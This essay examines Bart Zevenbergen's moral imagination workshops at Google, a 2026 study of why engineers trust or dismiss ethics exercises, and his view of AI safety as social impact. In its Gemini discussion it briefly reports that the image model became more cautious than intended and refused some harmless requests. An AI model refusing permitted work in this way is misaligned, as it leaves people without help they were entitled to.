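Each group writes a short opening statement and questions for the others, and the facilitator chairs a mock public hearing. At Google, participants typically got the role they were least comfortable with, so that they had to make arguments they normally would not.

Afterwards they discuss which moments stood out, what mattered most to each side, where the sides' interests conflicted and what each ought to do now. They read an expert analysis only after this discussion, and it raises three issues. The company acted without involving the people it affected, so they had no chance to give or refuse informed consent. It intervened in a complex system on a large scale, when it could have started small and expanded as evidence came in. It also made whole countries dependent on one developer for their rain.

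Nobody in the published cast speaks for Dryland's people, who asked for help and might lose most if the project stopped. The activists may mention them, but without a Dryland role, participants in the hearing probably turn against the company more easily than they should. The omission also makes consent look simpler than it is, because Dryland wanted the rain, Beeland did not, and they share the weather. Keeling and colleagues note that a different combination of roles can change which considerations seem important, so a facilitator could add a farmer from Dryland.

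In one exercise, participants consider a technology's effects from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement without knowing one's place in it. In another, they go through a list of types of harm and imagine how their product could cause them.

### Plotting one value against another

By the evaluation step, a team that has chosen four or five values has usually found about 20 tensions between them. Facilitators then briefly introduce moral theories as tools for looking at these tensions from several sides. Lange and colleagues describe engineering culture as often mainly consequentialist, as Zevenbergen did in 2015, and want engineers to consider other kinds of reasons too.

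Zevenbergen's teams then plotted one value against another. Google's engineers assumed that lower latency, meaning a shorter delay before a system responds, was always good. Many also said they cared about user well-being, but could not point to the part of the system that improved it. When they made well-being specific, for example by adjusting a product based on research into how people respond to it, the extra work could slow the system down. The graph let them discuss how much delay the improvement was worth.

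His best-known example at Berkeley Lab was a retrospective on Google's image generator. Asked for a picture of America's founding fathers, it had produced a group of men with different skin colours (he thought there might have been women too). His team drew a graph with historical accuracy on one axis and diversity on the other. Google's product in effect gave all the weight to diversity and none to accuracy, and the critics wanted the reverse. As Zevenbergen remembered it, the team settled somewhere in the middle, with a little more weight on accuracy when a request was historical. The graph contained no data and was meant to let people point to a position and say what it would mean technically, instead of just exchanging opinions.

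The episode matches the launch of image generation in Google's chatbot Gemini in early 2024, though he did not name the product. In Google's public explanation that February, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

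This suggests that it was a mistake to look for a single point on the graph. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor can get a varied group without any loss of accuracy. For the founding fathers, accuracy should come first, so the system mainly needed to distinguish between the two kinds of request. Zevenbergen's condition about historical requests is consistent with this.

Zevenbergen also said that somebody had turned up the diversity setting after the reviews but before the launch, a detail missing from Raghavan's account. He was speaking from memory and did not say who had done it or how he knew. If he was right, holding the ethical discussion earlier would not have been enough, because a workshop would also have missed the change unless its conclusions still guided whoever adjusted the setting.

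The action step is meant to make the conclusions last. Facilitators help the team write responsibility objectives, which are concrete commitments that go into its product plans or targets. A team might change the questions it asks users, or measure a product by something other than speed. Zevenbergen's favourite cases were teams that wanted "ammunition to say no". A vice president had asked each team to explore something it considered unethical, and the team spent the week working out how to justify refusing.

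## Evidence on the workshops and work after Google

Between 2019 and 2025, Zevenbergen's team at Google held more than 70 moral imagination workshops for about 1,000 people. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) look back on the workshops and ask why some engineers take an ethics exercise seriously and others dismiss it. They do not measure whether the workshops led to better products. Zevenbergen is one of the paper's seven authors and worked on its method and first draft.

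Their answer is epistemic trust, meaning how far engineers regard an ethics exercise, its leaders and its content as credible, relevant and usable. In their model, a well-designed workshop earns this trust, which makes engineers willing to take part, voice concerns and change their minds. That should improve their reasoning and make them more likely to act on it afterwards. A failure mode is a mismatch between the workshop and its setting that disrupts this process. Epistemic trust differs from feeling safe to speak in front of colleagues, since an engineer can feel safe and still think the session is a waste of time.

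The evidence consists of workshop materials, the facilitators' notes and debriefs, and interviews. Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich who was a visiting researcher at Google, observed 10 workshops without taking part and interviewed facilitators and some participants. The researchers chose a varied set of well-documented workshops for close study and picked out "critical incidents", such as when discussion stalled or a team called the exercise irrelevant. They sorted these incidents by cause, then checked the other workshops for the same patterns and for exceptions.

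Lange and colleagues chose their five dimensions of trust before sorting the incidents, so the incidents can illustrate the dimensions but can't show that five is the right number. The researchers also don't count how often each failure occurred. They call their findings "practitioner hypotheses", which seems about right.

### Why engineers stop listening

The paper lists 24 failure modes. Twenty each belong to a single dimension, and the other four arise when two dimensions conflict. The table gives one failure for each dimension, with a remedy that the facilitators used or recommend.

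| Dimension | What engineers need to believe | One way it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ethics bears on their own work | The story is so far in the future that they don't recognise their technology | Build the story around the team's project |
| Inclusivity | Everyone can speak and disagree | Senior engineers talk and junior ones defer | Collect written answers before the discussion |
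| Agency | The ethical questions are theirs to answer | They pass them on ("that's a policy decision") | Return to the decisions the team controls |
| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | A facilitator gets the technology wrong | Pair facilitators with complementary expertise |
| Alignment | Ethics supports their work | The conclusions never reach the product plans | Write them into documents the team already uses |

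In the interviews, tailoring the story to the team stood out as the most important factor in a workshop's success. This makes the method hard to copy outside Google, because few other organisations can afford science fiction writers to produce a new story for each team. The published example, about steering rain clouds, is deliberately remote from most engineers' work, so a team of database engineers might enjoy it without learning anything about databases.

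The early workshops at Google leaned towards precise definitions, but words like "deontology" alienated the engineers, so the facilitators switched to plain language. Zevenbergen's Oxford guidelines had asked technical researchers to work out what deontology would recommend. He and his Google colleagues found that they could make the same points without the word.

Some teams were suspicious from the start. In a group working on core computing infrastructure, one engineer said that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the facilitators had come to impose constraints on the design. The facilitators later gathered that earlier corporate training had made the team wary. They stopped to explain that the workshop was not a review and that the story was a chance for the team to examine its own choices. The engineers then took part more readily.

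Mistakes about the technology were harder to repair. One lead facilitator misdescribed the architecture of a complex networked system to the engineers who managed it, and several of them visibly withdrew. A second facilitator with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and showed how her colleague's ethical point still applied to the actual system. The team rejoined the discussion and found risks in the system's technical dependencies. In other workshops, the facilitators could not regain a team's confidence on the day.

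The remedies can also conflict. In one session, a senior manager spoke first, defended decisions he had already made and posted his views in the chat while everyone else was supposed to be thinking quietly. The facilitators asked for written answers before the next discussion and invited junior engineers by name to speak. By the afternoon, those engineers were challenging him. But in other sessions Lange observed, calling on quiet people produced only short, reluctant replies. Written answers are probably the safer remedy, because they give people something to say before anyone calls on them.

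Lange and colleagues turn these lessons into nine design principles. Besides the principles in the table, they advise facilitators to agree on the workshop's goals with the team beforehand, explain why professionals are being asked to role-play, and challenge assumptions without attacking the people who hold them. They also recommend groups of 8 to 16. Groups at Google averaged about 14 people, but some teams had more than 20, and these tended to make more superficial commitments.

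### Did the workshops work?

In 2023, Lange and colleagues said they were separately pursuing a "dedicated empirical research track" to measure how well the method changed a company's ethical culture, and planned to publish the findings. The 2026 paper is serious qualitative research, but it isn't that study. The paper acknowledges that it does not formally evaluate outcomes and cannot establish what any particular design choice caused.

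When teams wrote responsibility objectives into their product plans or targets, the facilitators saw continued attention to the issues in later project discussions. They typically saw little sign of this after workshops that ended in general discussion. This fits the theory that written commitments last longer, but keener teams may be more likely both to write objectives and to keep talking about the issues. The facilitators followed up only where they could, so they don't know how many teams kept their commitments.

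A team can drop even its written objectives for reasons unrelated to ethics. A company restructuring changed the scope of one project soon after its workshop, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. But the team had also made an internal website and a presentation for the whole company, which kept the discussion going and attracted interest from neighbouring teams. A study that counted only completed objectives would have recorded this workshop as a failure.

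All the teams volunteered, usually because a manager or team member saw some value in the exercise. The findings therefore describe what goes wrong under favourable conditions at one company, and do not cover teams that refused. The facilitators were also judging their own work, and three of the seven authors still worked for Google or Google DeepMind and owned stock in its parent company, Alphabet. The authors disclose all of this.

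Measurement was still possible despite these limits. Lange and colleagues cite a related method, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which places a social scientist or humanist in a laboratory for weeks or months. Studies of it have documented changes in what researchers consider and do. Google's programme could have compared teams' product plans before and after a workshop, or asked some volunteers to wait and used them as a comparison group. Waiting would have worked against the aim of reaching teams early, but delaying some of them by a few weeks would have been reasonable for the sake of better evidence.

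The paper still makes one fairly strong claim, that epistemic trust within teams is necessary, though not sufficient, for responsible innovation. The evidence doesn't establish that it is necessary. Engineers may change a design because a privacy review requires it, even if they don't trust the reviewers' judgment. Trust is more plausibly necessary for the workshops' specific aim, which was to get engineers to raise ethical questions without being required to.

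### The objection from profit

After Zevenbergen's talk at Berkeley Lab in September 2025, someone in the online audience asked how a company driven by profit can build technology with ethical intentions. He gave his team's usual answer at Google, which was that the company typically earns its money from people's continuing use of its services rather than from a single purchase such as a phone. He said people will use Google less if they stop trusting it, and their trust depends largely on whether they think it behaves ethically. He conceded that this argument is harder to sustain fully because these companies are huge and people have few alternatives to them.

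That concession matters a lot because if users have nowhere else to go, Google can lose their trust and keep most of their money. Even in a competitive market, the argument covers only harms that users notice and object to. It gives a company little reason to care about people who are affected by a product but don't use it, like the farmers in the rain story whose crops fail. Sometimes the use that brings in money is itself the problem, as when a video service keeps people watching until three in the morning.

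A warning in Zevenbergen's own 2026 paper also applies to this answer. If facilitators present ethics mainly as "good for the product", it may lose its capacity to challenge the product's direction. Lange and colleagues call this the risk of co-optation and connect it to critics of responsible innovation, including van Oudheusden (2014) and Genus and Stirling (2018), who worry that organisations can adopt ethics exercises while leaving their main technical plans largely unchanged. Balmer and others make the related criticism that a company can give ethicists the role of resident critic and then carry on as before.

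This is the most serious criticism the paper takes up. It would apply even if Zevenbergen were right that users' trust protects Google's income. A company that needs to look ethical could get much of the benefit by holding workshops, whatever its teams went on to build.

Lange and colleagues point to several safeguards. Teams attend voluntarily, facilitators ask questions instead of giving verdicts, and participants may conclude that they should not pursue a project. The teams that wanted help refusing a vice president's request are the best example of a workshop being used against management's wishes, although they already had doubts when they arrived. Lange and colleagues also accept that the facilitators work for the same company as the engineers, and that turning a moral concern into a product objective can reduce it to something that fits the schedule. They conclude that conflicts between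 commercial pressure and social values require forms of governance that workshops cannot provide.

That answers the audience's question better than the answer about trust does. But Zevenbergen had limited confidence in technology companies' internal governance. In the same talk, he said he had seen many cases in which people did not follow the rules and the project was "sadly let through". Outside regulation doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but he estimated that it arrives about six years late.

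### After Google

Zevenbergen ended his account of the workshops by calling them "a wonderful time" and saying it was time to leave Google and explore other paths. He gave no more specific reason. Berkeley Lab's notice implies that he had already left but gives no date.

Zevenbergen was exploring a venture focused on businesses built on scientific research, often called deep tech. He described it as a response to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. He summarised the report as finding that Europe had missed out on the internet, social media and AI economies, and might do better by encouraging companies to advance science and build businesses around it. He wanted to see whether his methods could help such an industry.

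He was open about his lack of experience with fundamental science, although he had worked on applied machine learning research at Google. The move to deep tech may be harder than it looks, because the technology takes a long time to develop. The Google workshops set their stories five or ten years ahead, and facilitators found that engineers lost interest when a story was too remote from their daily decisions. A materials scientist may be 20 years from a product and have no users to imagine yet.

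Zevenbergen had told engineers at Google that "the unexamined technology is not worth building", adapting Socrates. He asked the Berkeley scientists whether the same was true of research whose later consequences nobody had examined. Taken literally, the principle would rule out much basic science, whose uses are often impossible to foresee. It works better as a reason to keep examining consequences as the research develops than as a test to pass before starting.

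In January 2026 he began the fellowship at Stanford. It gives mid-career professionals $15,000 for a 12-month project, according to Stanford's *Ethics and Technology Practitioner Fellowship*. Frank McCourt funds the programme in association with Stanford's partnership with the Project Liberty Institute. Fellows can produce a policy paper, an online tool or a new professional network, among other things, but the programme does not accept proposals for academic research. The missing study of the workshops is therefore unlikely to come from the fellowship, although a fellow may evaluate a programme as part of a practical project.

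The themes for 2026 include meritocracy in the age of automation and overlooked populations in emerging technologies. Stanford's announcement says that each fellow will pursue an independent project but does not describe Zevenbergen's. Stanford's *Ethics and Technology Practitioner Fellows* page lists only his name and title. The programme scheduled its final showcase for November 9–13, 2026, but none of these pages reports a result from his project.

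### AI safety as social impact

The view of AI safety that Zevenbergen set out in the Berkeley talk rests on premises about how people and technology shape each other. He took these premises from several philosophers and also used them with engineers at Google. Langdon Winner warned in 1983 that people were "sleepwalking" through changes to the conditions of human life. Zevenbergen illustrated this by saying that people vote on social policy but not on what the next iPhone should look like. Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that the pursuit of efficiency had become a self-reinforcing force that humans no longer control.

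Zevenbergen took the line "the essence of technology is nothing technological" from Martin Heidegger, and read it as a reason to study what a technology does to people instead of how it works. Someone in the audience asked why he started from humans as technological beings and not, say, as social ones. He replied that technology largely determines how people conduct their social lives, and even called sociality a product of technology. His view of safety depends only on the weaker claim that technology can change how people live together even when it works as intended.

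The week before, he had attended an AI safety conference at Stanford. He liked it, but noticed that almost everyone treated safety as a matter of reliability or robustness, such as whether a drone can navigate without hurting anyone or a truck can drive safely through the streets. He argued that safety should also cover social impact, and some participants told him afterwards that they had never thought about their technology that way. His complaint concerns one conference, so it doesn't show how common the narrow view is among people who work on AI safety.

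Zevenbergen named three harms that he said were not reliability problems:

- People are losing a shared reality, because generative AI makes it easy to produce believable falsehoods and adapt them to particular audiences.
- People who rely on AI tools exercise their memory and critical reasoning less, which could lead to cognitive decline across society.
- AI will replace jobs.

He is right about deliberate disinformation, since a more reliable model would only make fakes more convincing. But a chatbot that invents a court case also damages shared reality, and that is a reliability problem. Google's picture of the founding fathers falls between these two cases, since Google deliberately tuned for variety but did not intend the historical error.

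His claim about cognitive decline needs more support, because he said that people had noticed the effect but cited no study. People can use a skill less without losing it, and someone who stops memorising facts may spend the time on harder problems. To show a decline, researchers would need to test what people can still do without the tool. They would need further evidence to extend the result from individuals to a whole society.

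Zevenbergen recalled a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive that AI would replace 40% of jobs within five years. He did not believe the figure and offered none of his own; his point was about where the technology was heading. That is enough to make job loss a subject for AI safety in his broad sense, but it isn't enough to estimate how large the problem will be or how soon to prepare for it.

The talk does not discuss misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, or the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. When Zevenbergen spoke of an "autonomous force", he meant the joint development of humans and technology, not an AI system acting on its own. Misalignment also does not fit clearly into his contrast between reliability and social impact, because a system could pursue the wrong goal very reliably. In 2023, Lange and colleagues briefly mentioned technical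 work on aligning AI with human values. They counted it among several critical efforts in which too little attention goes to the meetings where teams decide what to build.

Zevenbergen's method is used in those meetings, where his three harms are difficult to address. A team can decide to label its generated images or make a writing tool ask questions before answering. But it has much less influence over how many jobs disappear when thousands of companies adopt similar tools.
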